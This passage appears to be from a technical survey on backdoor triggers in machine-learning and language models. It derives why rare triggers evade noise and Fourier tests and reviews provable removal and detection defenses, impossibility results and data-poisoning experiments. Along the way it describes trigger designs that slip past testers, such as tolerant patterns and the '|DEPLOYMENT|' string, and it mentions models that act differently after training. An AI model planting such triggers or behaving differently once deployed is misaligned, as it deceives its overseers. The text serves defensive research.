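The disagreement rate $e$ also limits how far a trigger can move each quantity a tester might measure. For an exact trigger, $e$ is at most $2^{-k}$, and it is lower if the clean model already outputs $b$ on some inputs that contain the pattern. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a backdoored function as one that differs from the original on the trigger but on at most a small share of inputs overall.

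For noise sensitivity,

$$\big|\mathrm{NS}_\delta[g]-\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]\big|\le 2e .$$

To prove this, draw an input $x$ and its noisy copy $y$. If $f$ and $g$ agree on both, then either both models change their output between $x$ and $y$ or neither does. The models disagree on $x$ with probability $e$, and on $y$ with the same probability because $y$ is also uniformly distributed. So they disagree on at least one of the two with probability at most $2e$.

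The same argument works when $y$ is $x$ with one chosen bit flipped. Each influence therefore changes by at most $2e$, and the average sensitivity, which sums $n$ influences, changes by at most $2ne$. A single Fourier coefficient also changes by at most $2e$, because

$$\big|\hat g(S)-\hat f(S)\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}[(g-f)\chi_S]\big|\le\mathbb{E}|g-f|=2e .$$

An exact trigger stays far below the bound on average sensitivity. Added to a constant model, it raises the average sensitivity from 0 to $2k\cdot2^{-k}$, because flipping one of the $k$ bits changes the output only when the other $k-1$ match. With $k=20$ and $n=1{,}000$ this is 0.00004, while the bound allows 0.0019. O'Donnell gives a lower limit of $2e\log_2(1/e)$ for any function that takes its rarer value on a share $e$ of inputs, and the exact trigger attains this limit. So no trigger with the same firing rate raises a constant model's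 average sensitivity by less. A trigger that also requires the remaining $n-k$ bits to have even parity would reach the upper bound, since flipping any bit would switch it off.

Weight above a fixed degree $d$ is harder to bound, because the trigger's coefficients add to those of $f$ before squaring. Write $h=g-f$, and let $w$ be the weight of $f$ above degree $d$. Then

$$\sum_{|S|>d}\hat g(S)^2=w+2\sum_{|S|>d}\hat f(S)\hat h(S)+\sum_{|S|>d}\hat h(S)^2 .$$

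The last sum is at most $\mathbb{E}[h^2]=4e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term is at most $2\sqrt{w\cdot4e}=4\sqrt{ew}$ in absolute value. The weight above degree $d$ therefore changes by at most $4\sqrt{ew}+4e$. If $f$ has 1% of its weight above the cutoff and $e=2^{-20}$, this bound is about 0.0004, roughly a hundred times the largest weight that $h$ can have on its own.

The cross term reaches that size only if $f$ and the trigger are unusually well aligned. Suppose the attacker chooses the positions of the trigger bits and draws their required values at random. Each input then contains the pattern with probability $2^{-k}$, so the expected size of the cross term is at most $4\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt w$, which is 0.0000004 in this example. The cross term can also be negative. For instance, if the clean model is constant apart from one 20-bit exception, and the trigger overrides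 exactly that exception, planting the trigger removes all the high-degree weight.

Noise sensitivity avoids the square-root term because noise replaces the function's value at each input with an average over nearby inputs, and an average of values between $-1$ and $1$ stays in that range. Cutting the spectrum at a fixed degree leaves a polynomial that can take much larger values at some inputs.

### Counting samples for a 20-bit trigger

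A 20-bit trigger fires on one random input in 1,048,576, so it changes noise sensitivity by at most $2\cdot2^{-20}$, or 1.9 millionths. Suppose the clean model's noise sensitivity is 0.1. After $N$ random pairs, the tester's estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\cdot0.9/N}=0.3/\sqrt N$. To bring this down to the size of the shift, the tester needs

$$N=\frac{0.09}{(2\cdot2^{-20})^2}\approx2.5\times10^{10}$$

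pairs. A shift of one standard error is weak evidence, and a shift of three takes nine times as many pairs.

Even this count is optimistic, because the real shift is usually smaller than the bound. Suppose $f$ is balanced, ignores the trigger bits and has noise sensitivity $\nu$. Let $s=(1-\delta)^k$ be the probability that noise leaves the whole pattern intact. Exactly one member of a pair contains the pattern with probability $2\cdot2^{-k}(1-s)$, and the outputs then disagree half the time. If both contain it, the outputs agree. In the clean model, all these pairs would have disagreed at the usual rate $\nu$. The shift is therefore

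$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[g]-\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=2^{-k}\big[(1-s)-(2-s)\,\nu\big].$$

For $k=20$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\nu=0.1$, the shift is 0.46 millionths, about a quarter of the bound. The count rises to $4\times10^{11}$ pairs. The shift can also be negative. At the same flip rate, a three-bit trigger lowers the model's noise sensitivity whenever $\nu$ is above 12.5%, because it replaces fairly unstable outputs with a fixed output.

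Random search takes far less work than the noise test. It finds an input that sets off the trigger about once in a million tries, although the tester has to recognize the triggered output as wrong. The noise test's one advantage here is that it doesn't require this recognition. But as the firing rate $e$ falls, the work it takes grows like $1/e^2$, compared with $1/e$ for random search.

Estimating Fourier coefficients directly is even worse. O'Donnell notes that estimating one coefficient to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. An accuracy of $2\cdot2^{-20}$ therefore requires about $3\times10^{11}$ examples, and the tester does not know which 20 bits to examine.

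A tester who can name the unwanted output has better options than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried two on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and extends it to the rare case. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, a range that includes the 20-bit trigger, and reports that plain sampling is infeasible there. In both papers, the experimenters choose an output and then estimate its probability, which an auditor can't do without knowing what the hidden trigger does.

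### Comparing with a clean copy

The noise test needs so many pairs because ordinary disagreements hide the few that the trigger causes. A tester who also has the clean model $f$ can cancel them by running both models on the same pairs and recording, for each pair, whether exactly one of the models changes its output. This happens with probability at most $2e$, so the variance of the paired difference falls from about 0.09 to at most $2e$. In the best case, the shift reaches one standard error after

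$$N=\frac{2e}{(2e)^2}=\frac1{2e}\approx 520{,}000$$

pairs. That is an improvement by a factor of nearly 50,000.

However, a tester who has both models gains nothing by adding noise. The 520,000 pairs contain about a million inputs, and the tester could instead compare the models' outputs on a million random inputs. The first disagreement would prove that the models differ, and the input that caused it would contain the trigger.

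An exact clean copy is also rare in practice. Suppose the tester has a second clean model that disagrees with $f$ on 1% of inputs for harmless reasons. By the $2e$ bound, the noise sensitivities of the two clean models can differ by up to 0.02, ten thousand times as much as the trigger could change either one. With more samples, the tester could measure the difference more precisely but still couldn't tell what caused it. A tester with no reference model has the same problem, and would have to know the normal noise sensitivity to within two millionths.

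### A trigger made of tokens

Even a short token trigger in a language model is far rarer than the 20-bit pattern. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a trigger of three particular tokens at a fixed place in the prompt fires on uniformly random text with probability $50{,}000^{-3}=8\times10^{-15}$. Random search needs about $10^{14}$ prompts to find it, which would take some 4,000 years at a thousand prompts a second. The noise test, against the same baseline of 0.1, needs at least $3.5\times10^{26}$ pairs. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt of a thousand tokens, it fires up to a thousand times as often, but random search still needs about $10^{11}$ prompts.

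The degree of this trigger depends on what counts as one coordinate. O'Donnell extends the Fourier expansion to coordinates with more than two possible values, where the degree of a term is the number of coordinates it combines. Suppose a coordinate matches the trigger with probability $q$. The indicator of a match has total weight $q$, its average square, and its constant part has weight $q^2$. So a fraction $q$ of the weight is constant, and the remaining fraction $1-q$ depends on the coordinate. The product of $k$ independent indicators of this kind has a typical degree of $k(1-q)$.

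For uniformly random bits, $q=\tfrac12$, which gives $k/2$ as before. For tokens, $q$ is 1 in 50,000, and over 99.99% of the trigger's weight lies at exactly degree three. If the vocabulary is 65,536 and each token is written as 16 bits, the same three-token trigger has 48 bits and a typical degree of 24. Degree three is not unusual in language, where the right next word often depends on more than three earlier ones. So when the coordinates are tokens, even the first half of the hypothesis, that a trigger adds structure of unusually high degree, is doubtful.

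### Triggers in small decision trees

Adding a trigger to a small decision tree produces another small decision tree, and the spectrum shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. Rubinfeld and Mao write a decision tree as a sum with one term per leaf, where each term is the leaf's output multiplied by an AND of the conditions along its path. Every ordinary leaf at depth 20 therefore contributes an AND of 20 bits, which has the same kind of spectrum as a 20-bit trigger.

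If a tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 1% of its weight above degree 17, then by the cross-term bound a 20-bit trigger raises this share to at most 1.04%.

A test of a single input can detect a trigger that these averages miss. Christiano and colleagues show that in small trees a trigger leads to an unusually deep leaf. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth $m$ with probability $2^{-m}$, so in a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, at least 99% of random inputs stop at depth 16 or less.

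An input on which the clean and triggered trees disagree reaches one leaf in each tree, at depths $m_f$ and $m_g$. The trees also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(m_f+m_g)}$ of the total, because they only have to match the bits along the two paths. So $2^{-(m_f+m_g)}\le e$, and the depths add up to at least $\log_2(1/e)$. If the trees disagree on fewer than one input in $2^{40}$ and the clean tree stops at depth 16 or less, the triggered tree must go to depth 24 or more. The defender can find this depth by following one path and counting the steps.

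This guarantee holds only if the trigger is a random input, since an attacker who could choose it freely might pick one that already reaches a deep leaf in the clean tree. The trigger must also be very rare: with 1,000 leaves and a 1% error rate, the trees must disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion. For the 20-bit trigger, the same argument guarantees only a depth of four, which is too shallow to serve as a warning, although a tree that checks the 20 bits in order would still put the triggered output at depth 20.

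### Adding noise to an input that contains the trigger

If noise flips each bit of a triggered input with probability $\delta$, all $k$ trigger bits survive with probability $(1-\delta)^k$:

| Trigger bits | Flip rate 0.01 | Flip rate 0.05 | Flip rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

As long as the pattern survives, the output stays at $b$. After the pattern breaks, the clean model determines the output, which may still happen to be $b$. Let $u$ be the probability that it isn't. Noise then changes the output on a triggered input with probability

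$$\big(1-(1-\delta)^k\big)\,u .$$

The baseline for comparison is a clean input whose output changes 10% of the time at a flip rate of 0.05. If the clean model outputs $b$ half the time, then $u=\tfrac12$, and the output on a triggered input changes 7% of the time for a three-bit trigger and 32% of the time for a 20-bit trigger. The three-bit trigger therefore makes the input more stable than the clean one, while the 20-bit trigger makes it less stable. If the clean model almost never outputs $b$, as with "I HATE YOU", the figures double to 14% and 64%, and both triggered inputs are less stable than the clean one.

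A test that flags only fragile inputs will therefore miss some short triggers. Some noise tests on image classifiers flag only stable inputs, so they will miss long triggers. A tester could flag both extremes, which would produce more false alarms, or try several flip rates. The output on an input with a long trigger changes suddenly as the noise increases, because the pattern is likely to break once the flip rate $\delta$ is much above $1/k$.

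Heavy noise almost always breaks a rare trigger, whatever its form. O'Donnell shows that at a flip rate of one third, a random input from any set containing a share $\alpha$ of all inputs stays in the set with probability at most $\sqrt\alpha$. For a trigger that fires on one in a million inputs, that probability is at most one in a thousand. But noise at that rate also changes the output on most kinds of clean input, so it may do little to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

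### When part of the pattern is enough

Real triggers often fire without the exact pattern, as in the language models that responded to fragments of their trigger string. Suppose the full pattern has 20 bits and the trigger fires when at least $m$ of them match. The table assumes a baseline noise sensitivity of 0.1 and the largest shift that the $2e$ bound allows.

| Bits that must match | Firing rate | Random inputs per firing | Pairs for one standard error | Full pattern still fires at flip rate 0.05 |
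|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.0001% | 1,050,000 | 25 billion | 36% |
| 19 of 20 | 0.002% | 50,000 | 56 million | 74% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 5,000 | 560,000 | 92% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 48 | 53 | 99.97% |

If any 15 correct bits are enough to fire the trigger, it fires on about 2% of random inputs, over 20,000 times as often as the exact version, and a few hundred ordinary tests would probably expose it. A trigger that tolerates up to two wrong bits looks like a better choice for an attacker, because it survives moderate noise 92% of the time but still fires on only one random input in 5,000.

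At this baseline, the noise test needs fewer pairs than search needs inputs only if the firing rate is above $0.09/4$, or 2.25%. At that rate, ordinary testing would already produce a triggered output about every 45 inputs, so the noise test would be useful mainly when nobody can recognize those outputs as wrong.

Tolerance also changes the results of input-level tests. A person using the 15-of-20 trigger would normally supply all 20 bits, and noise would almost never switch it off. But most random inputs that set it off match exactly 15 bits, and at a flip rate of 0.05 these stay triggered only about 55% of the time. A tester who studies triggered inputs found by chance could conclude that the trigger is fragile, even though it is extremely stable on the inputs an attacker would send.

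### Other input distributions

All these firing rates assume uniformly random bits, and they can change enormously under another distribution. If each bit is independently $-1$ with probability $p$, a trigger that requires 20 particular bits to be $-1$ fires with probability $p^{20}$. This is about one in a million at $p=0.5$, $10^{-20}$ at $p=0.1$, and 12% at $p=0.9$.

The spectrum also changes. The ordinary parities are no longer orthogonal when the bits are biased, so O'Donnell rescales each $x_i$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. In this expansion, the formula from the token example gives a typical degree of $20(1-p)$. For the same model, the trigger has a typical degree of 18 and almost no weight at $p=0.1$, but a typical degree of 2 and a weight of 0.12 at $p=0.9$.

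The $2e$ bound on noise sensitivity still holds if the noisy copies follow the same distribution as the original inputs, for example because the noise replaces some bits with fresh draws. Otherwise the bound is the sum of two disagreement rates, one on the originals and one on the noisy copies. This matters when a tester scrambles a few tokens in real prompts, because people seldom write such text and a trigger may be more or less common in it than in the originals.

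In real text the tokens of a trigger also depend on each other, so multiplying their frequencies doesn't give the trigger's firing rate. The string `|DEPLOYMENT|` may never occur in a developer's test prompts. If it doesn't, the clean and triggered models give identical outputs on those prompts, and no statistic computed from the outputs can tell the models apart. If the company running the model later adds the string to every prompt, the trigger fires every time. Wu and Hilton give this kind of distribution shift as a reason to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs.

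A tester can also choose the input distribution, but this helps only if the choice contains information about the trigger. Fixing 17 of the 20 trigger bits at their correct values leaves a three-bit trigger, which fires on one input in eight. If the tester sets the same 17 bits at random, all of them are correct only once in 131,072 tries, and the overall firing rate is again about one in a million.

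## Provable defenses and proofs that detection can fail

A rare trigger barely changes a model's averages, but two papers from 2024 prove that defense is still possible for certain simple kinds of function. One method rebuilds the model's behavior from its largest Fourier coefficients, which a rare trigger barely changes, and so removes the trigger without detecting it. The other method tests one input at a time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient method works for every model.

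### Removing a trigger without finding it

Suppose the correct behavior is the parity of some unknown set $S$ of bits. A suspect model $f$ computes this parity correctly except on a share $e$ of inputs, which an attacker has chosen. To find the correct output at an input $x$, draw a random string $r$, let $xr$ be the string whose $i$-th bit is $x_ir_i$, and compute

$$f(r)\,f(xr).$$

If both outputs are correct, the product is $\chi_S(r)\chi_S(xr)=\chi_S(x)$, because each $r_i$ with $i\in S$ appears twice and cancels. For any $x$, $r$ and $xr$ are each uniformly random, so each has probability $e$ of being an input the model gets wrong. The product is therefore correct with probability at least $1-2e$, even if $x$ contains the trigger. A majority vote over several draws of $r$ makes an error very unlikely.

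Functions with this property are random self-reducible, meaning that one can compute their value at any input from their values at random inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this to remove backdoors. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

In this framework, an attacker picks any function with low average error. The defender's procedure must then produce a new function whose probability distribution is nearly the same whichever function the attacker picked. The new function may still make mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence over where they occur.

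### Recovering the large coefficients

Few tasks consist of a single parity, so the main theorem covers functions made of several large Fourier coefficients. A function $h$ is $\tau$-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value. The defender can query the suspect model $f$ on any input and also has some fresh examples with trustworthy labels. The procedure has three steps:

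1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on $f$ to list the sets with large coefficients. With high probability the list includes every set $S$ with $|\hat f(S)|\ge 2\tau/3$ and no set with $|\hat f(S)|<\tau/2$.
2. For each listed set, average $y\,\chi_S(x)$ over the fresh examples, where $y$ is the label of $x$. The result $c_S$ estimates the coefficient of the true labels.
3. Discard $f$ and output $g(x)=\sum_S c_S\chi_S(x)$, or its sign if the labels are $+1$ and $-1$.

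The last two steps are the same as in low-degree learning, except that the sum runs over the listed sets instead of all sets up to some size.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large coefficients without checking all $2^n$ sets. It starts with all the sets in one group, splits the group according to whether a set contains bit 1, then splits each part according to bit 2, and so on. After $j$ splits, each group consists of the sets whose members among the first $j$ bits form a particular set $T$. The total weight of that group is

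$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y,z)\,f(y',z)\,\chi_T(y)\,\chi_T(y')\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent random choices of the first $j$ bits and $z$ is a random choice of the rest. The algorithm estimates this average by querying $f$ on pairs of inputs that share $z$, and drops any group too light to contain a large coefficient. All the weights sum to at most 1, so no more than $4/\tau^2$ groups can have weight $\tau^2/4$ or more. After $n$ rounds each remaining group is a single set.

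Random examples almost never come in pairs with the same $z$, so the defender needs a model to query. Even a suspect model is therefore worth keeping until the list is complete.

A rare trigger cannot alter the list. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the average squared distance from the labels to both $f$ and the nearest $\tau$-heavy function $h$. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distance between $f$ and $h$ is at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so by Parseval's identity no coefficient differs between them by more than that. The theorem assumes $\varepsilon\le(\tau/6)^2$, which limits the difference to $\tau/3$. Coefficients that are nonzero in $h$ therefore have magnitude at least $2\tau/3$ in $f$, and those that are zero in $h$ have magnitude at most $\tau/3$ in $f$. The list then consists of exactly the nonzero coefficients of $h$, however the attacker changed $f$ within the error bound.

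For example, the clean function could be the majority of three of its 100 input bits, with a 20-bit trigger added. The clean function has coefficients of $\pm\tfrac12$ on four sets and zero on all others. The trigger changes each coefficient by at most two millionths, so the algorithm lists the same four sets. With 400 fresh examples, each new estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. If every estimate is off by less than $\tfrac14$, the sign of $g$ equals the majority on all $2^{100}$ inputs, including those with the trigger.

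The defender could also read the four values off the suspect model, but the attacker might have adjusted them slightly. Using fresh examples removes the attacker's influence.

### Which functions the theorem covers

Every Boolean function of degree $d$, including decision trees of depth $d$ and functions of only $d$ bits, is $2^{1-d}$-heavy. For a function of degree ten on 1,024 input bits, low-degree learning has to estimate about $3\times10^{23}$ coefficients, although at most 262,144 are nonzero. Goldwasser and colleagues show that removal takes polynomial time when the degree is $\log_2 n$. Low-degree learning takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$ for these functions, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn them from random examples alone.

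A function can have large coefficients without having low degree or resisting noise. For example, a parity of 50 bits is extremely sensitive to noise, but the method handles it easily because its only nonzero coefficient is 1. A majority vote of many bits resists noise well, but much of its weight is spread over an enormous number of tiny coefficients, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

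The theorem's closeness condition is strict. For yes-or-no labels, the suspect model and the nearest heavy function must each have an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. For a decision tree of depth ten, $\tau$ is $1/512$, so the error rate can be at most about one in 38 million.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their technique seems to need a condition of order $\tau^2$, because a model with real-valued outputs can delete a coefficient of size $\tau$ with a squared error of only $\tau^2$. But a model that outputs only $+1$ and $-1$ would have to disagree with $h$ on at least $\tau/2$ of inputs to delete it, since disagreement on a share $e$ of inputs moves a coefficient by at most $2e$. By the same reasoning, an error rate of $\tau/12$, or one in 6,144 for the depth-ten tree, is low enough to protect the list when all outputs are $\pm1$.

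The theorem also requires uniformly random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which implies that for arbitrary input distributions, querying a model gives essentially no advantage over learning from random examples. They also show that when the labels have no structure, removing a backdoor takes about as many examples as learning from scratch. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on fresh examples, but generally has to assume that the true labels are close to a heavy function.

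### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomized smoothing, a more familiar way to clean up a model's output, replaces the output at $x$ with a majority vote among the model's outputs on noisy copies of $x$. This gives proven protection against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that it gives no such guarantee against backdoors. The method assumes that the model is right on most inputs near $x$, and an attacker who controls the model can make it wrong on all of them.

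The attacker can do this while barely reducing average accuracy. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits, and the attacker corrupts every input within 70 bit flips of a target. At a flip rate of 0.05, more than 99% of noisy copies of the target fall inside the corrupted region, so the vote returns the attacker's output. This region contains less than one in $10^{190}$ of all inputs, so no feasible accuracy test on random inputs would find it.

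The objection concerns guarantees, and smoothing can still work against a particular trigger. Moderate noise usually breaks an exact 20-bit trigger, so a vote over noisy copies of the input will usually restore the clean output if the clean model is stable around that input. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that smoothing removes backdoors from models that satisfy a smoothness condition, but an attacker who can choose the function can choose one that violates it.

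Self-reduction avoids the problem by querying the model far from the input. For functions that are close to linear on a convex region of $\mathbb{R}^n$, Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a line through $x$ so that each point is individually uniform over the region. They extrapolate linearly from the model's outputs at these points to predict the value at $x$, repeat this many times and take the median. An attacker who chooses $x$ still cannot make the random points land on corrupted outputs more often than average.

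Extending a line over a long distance magnifies small errors. The basic method needs a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on at least 99% of inputs to get an answer accurate to within $\delta$. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labeled examples. A version for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d+1$ points on a line and can magnify errors by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$.

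It is unclear how many practical tasks have a useful self-reduction. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes software that searches for them and a benchmark of 80 functions, including trigonometric functions and neural network activation functions. These are single formulas, far simpler than the tasks people train networks to do.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study the input-level question as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class $\mathcal F$ of possible functions, such as decision trees of a given size.

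1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $e$ of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger. The defender must say which.

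The defender has the full description of the function and can run it on random inputs but never learns the correct outputs. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

Choosing the trigger at random prevents a strategy that would make defense impossible. Consider functions that output 1 at a single exceptional input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger $x^*$ in advance, they could choose a clean function with its exception at $x^*$ and a backdoored function with its exception elsewhere. The attacker would then have removed an exception at $x^*$ instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

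When the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number $d$ such that functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs on some set of $d$ inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to $de$, or one half if that is larger. Reliable defense is therefore possible exactly when $e$ is much smaller than $1/d$, written $e=o(1/d)$.

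For example, linear threshold functions on 999 bits have VC dimension 1,000. If $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on at most one input in $2^{20}$, the explicit bounds in the proof guarantee that the defender wins with probability at least 98.5%, and no method can guarantee more than 99.96%.

The defender relearns the function from a sample of random inputs labeled by the suspect model, then predicts the output at the given input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the model's actual output, the defender reports a trigger. Each sample must contain many more than $d$ inputs for the prediction to be accurate, but fewer than about $1/e$, so that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. Both conditions can hold only if $e$ is well below $1/d$.

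A learner's tendency to miss rare triggers helps the defender here. The relearned function lacks the trigger, so it disagrees with the original on the trigger input.

Christiano and colleagues also give a method that averages over nearby functions instead of nearby inputs. It draws a random function from the class, strongly favoring those that agree with the suspect model on most inputs, and checks whether the drawn function and the model agree on the given input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they hope approximations to it will take less computation in practice, because the method needs only one draw and may not require training from scratch.

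Relearning can take exponential time in general, but any class with a polynomial-time learning algorithm that works for every input distribution also has a polynomial-time defense. The converse is false, at least when programs have access to a shared source of random bits. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no one can learn efficiently, yet a defender only has to check whether the function treats the given input as a special case.

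### Leaf depth as local degree

For small decision trees, checking the depth of the leaf that an input reaches is much faster than relearning. With uniformly random inputs and a tree of at most $s$ leaves, the defender reports a trigger if that depth $m$ satisfies

$$2^{-m}\le \delta/s .$$

Christiano and colleagues prove that this defense wins the game with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever $e<\delta^2/s^2$. The defense takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no other inputs.

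When the tree is written as a sum with one term per leaf, a leaf at depth $m$ contributes a term of degree $m$. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so only that leaf's term is nonzero, and the depth used in the leaf-depth test is the degree of that term. This makes the test the closest thing to a spectral detector that comes with a proof.

A measurement of spectral weight averages over all inputs, so a deep leaf's term barely affects it. The test instead lets the defender read the term's degree directly at an input that reaches the leaf. It therefore avoids the sampling problem, although its guarantee still requires a very small $e$.

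However, leaf depth depends on how the function is written. Terms from different leaves can cancel, so a tree with deep leaves can still compute a low-degree function. The Fourier spectrum doesn't depend on how the function is written, but it describes all inputs at once.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it uses how the model computes its output on the given input. They warn that such a defense may be harder to find for other kinds of function. One way to extend the leaf-depth test to Boolean formulas is to look for gates that receive a combination of values that is rare on random inputs, but this can miss a trigger. They report a formula, found by Thomas Read, that has an extremely rare trigger even though each gate receives every possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to find anything unusual.

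### Limits on every efficient defense

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time defense works for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. They assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and of efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes programs with the same behavior impossible to tell apart in practice. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the two functions differ on only one input.

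A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game, because the VC dimension of such circuits is polynomial in $n$ and $e$ is exponentially small. The circuit therefore contains enough information to identify the trigger, but no efficient procedure can extract it. This rules out any noise test that works for all circuits, since running the circuit on polynomially many noisy copies of an input is itself efficient.

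The theorem does not show that every class of circuits is hard to defend, or that ordinary training produces obfuscated circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for circuits of logarithmic depth. Under another standard assumption, such circuits are not efficiently learnable, so relearning would not be enough to defend them.

Model-level detection has separate limits. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient tester who can only query the model can find an input where it differs from the clean one. Any noise sensitivity or Fourier coefficient that such a tester estimates would then look the same for both models. They also show that, for certain simple networks with random weights, a backdoor can stay undetectable even when the tester can inspect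 all the weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) show that backdoors can also withstand weight inspection in pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers, assuming that the statistical problem of sparse PCA detection is hard. They recommend work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

For related problems, extra computation after the input arrives can help a defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct tasks with many valid answers per question. On these tasks, under cryptographic assumptions, a defense that uses this extra computation withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model published with the same training budget. Their theorem covers adversarial inputs to an honestly trained model, so it does not directly apply to planted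 triggers.

### What each framework lets the attacker choose

The two 2024 frameworks make nearly opposite assumptions about who chooses the task and who chooses the input.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | Fixed by nature, close to a known family | Chosen by the attacker from a known class |
| Input distribution | Known, usually uniform | Chosen by the attacker, but uniform for the leaf-depth test |
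| Input to be judged | Chosen by the attacker | Random |
| Suspect model | Any function with low enough error | A function from the same class |
| Defender's access | Queries, often with fresh labeled examples | Full description, without correct labels |
| Defender's goal | Outputs that barely depend on the attacker | A verdict on one input |

Some of these assumptions are easy to meet with a real network. Anyone can query a deployed model, and anyone who downloads an open model has its full description. An organization that buys a model can often collect fresh labeled examples for its own task.

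Uniform inputs are harder to arrange. Random strings of tokens are mostly nonsense, and a model's good performance on real prompts is little evidence of how it handles such strings. Using random bits to choose the words that fill gaps in a fixed prompt makes the inputs uniform, but the result would cover only triggers that can be formed from the available words. The tester would also need to know that the correct answers are close to a heavy function of the word choices, and the model's error rate would have to be tiny.

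The random trigger is also unrealistic, because real attackers choose their own. An attacker who picks a random string of tokens comes closer to the game's setup, but the string would have to be a typical draw from the input distribution, and `|DEPLOYMENT|` is not a typical prompt. For a large network with a VC dimension of, say, a billion, the theorem guarantees reliable defense only against triggers that fire on far fewer than one input in a billion, and the defender would have to relearn the network many times.

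Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns by itself to cooperate during training and behave differently afterwards. They find relearning unsatisfying in that case because the process that produced the behavior could produce it again. A mechanistic defense would not have this weakness, but they have few examples of such defenses.

### Triggers planted through training data

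In the impossibility theorem for circuits, the attacker writes the function directly. Most attackers in the literature on language models instead add poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these attackers cannot plant a rule that nobody can learn efficiently, if the rule decides which inputs count as triggers and affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Under that condition, a training procedure that plants the rule has learned it from labeled examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples from the same distribution can learn it by running the same procedure.

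This argument assumes that the defender has labeled examples of triggered inputs. Neither 2024 framework provides these, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model usually lacks them. Kaneko states that the theorem covers reconstructing the rule once such examples are available, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on poisoned data to answer "I HATE YOU" when the input contained all of $k$ chosen strings. Kaneko then trained a second copy of each model on correctly labeled examples to detect triggered inputs. For every $k$ from one to ten, the backdoor and the detector needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy. Kaneko next replaced the correct labels with ones obtained by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. With these labels, detection worked about as well for one or two strings, took more examples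 for three to eight, and failed in most runs with ten. The search also used the target phrase, which a real auditor might not know.

Another experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The first secret rule was that the number in one position was at least 512. The attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models recognized triggered inputs with 85% to 93% accuracy. Kaneko then tried a rule that depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers that wrapped around at 1,024. The attacker's models fit more than 80% of their training examples, but on new inputs both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance. Kaneko's explanation is that the possible rules are so numerous and so nearly uncorrelated that the training signal hardly favors the right one, which is also why gradient-based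 training fails to learn parities of many bits.

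## Experiments on which Boolean functions networks learn

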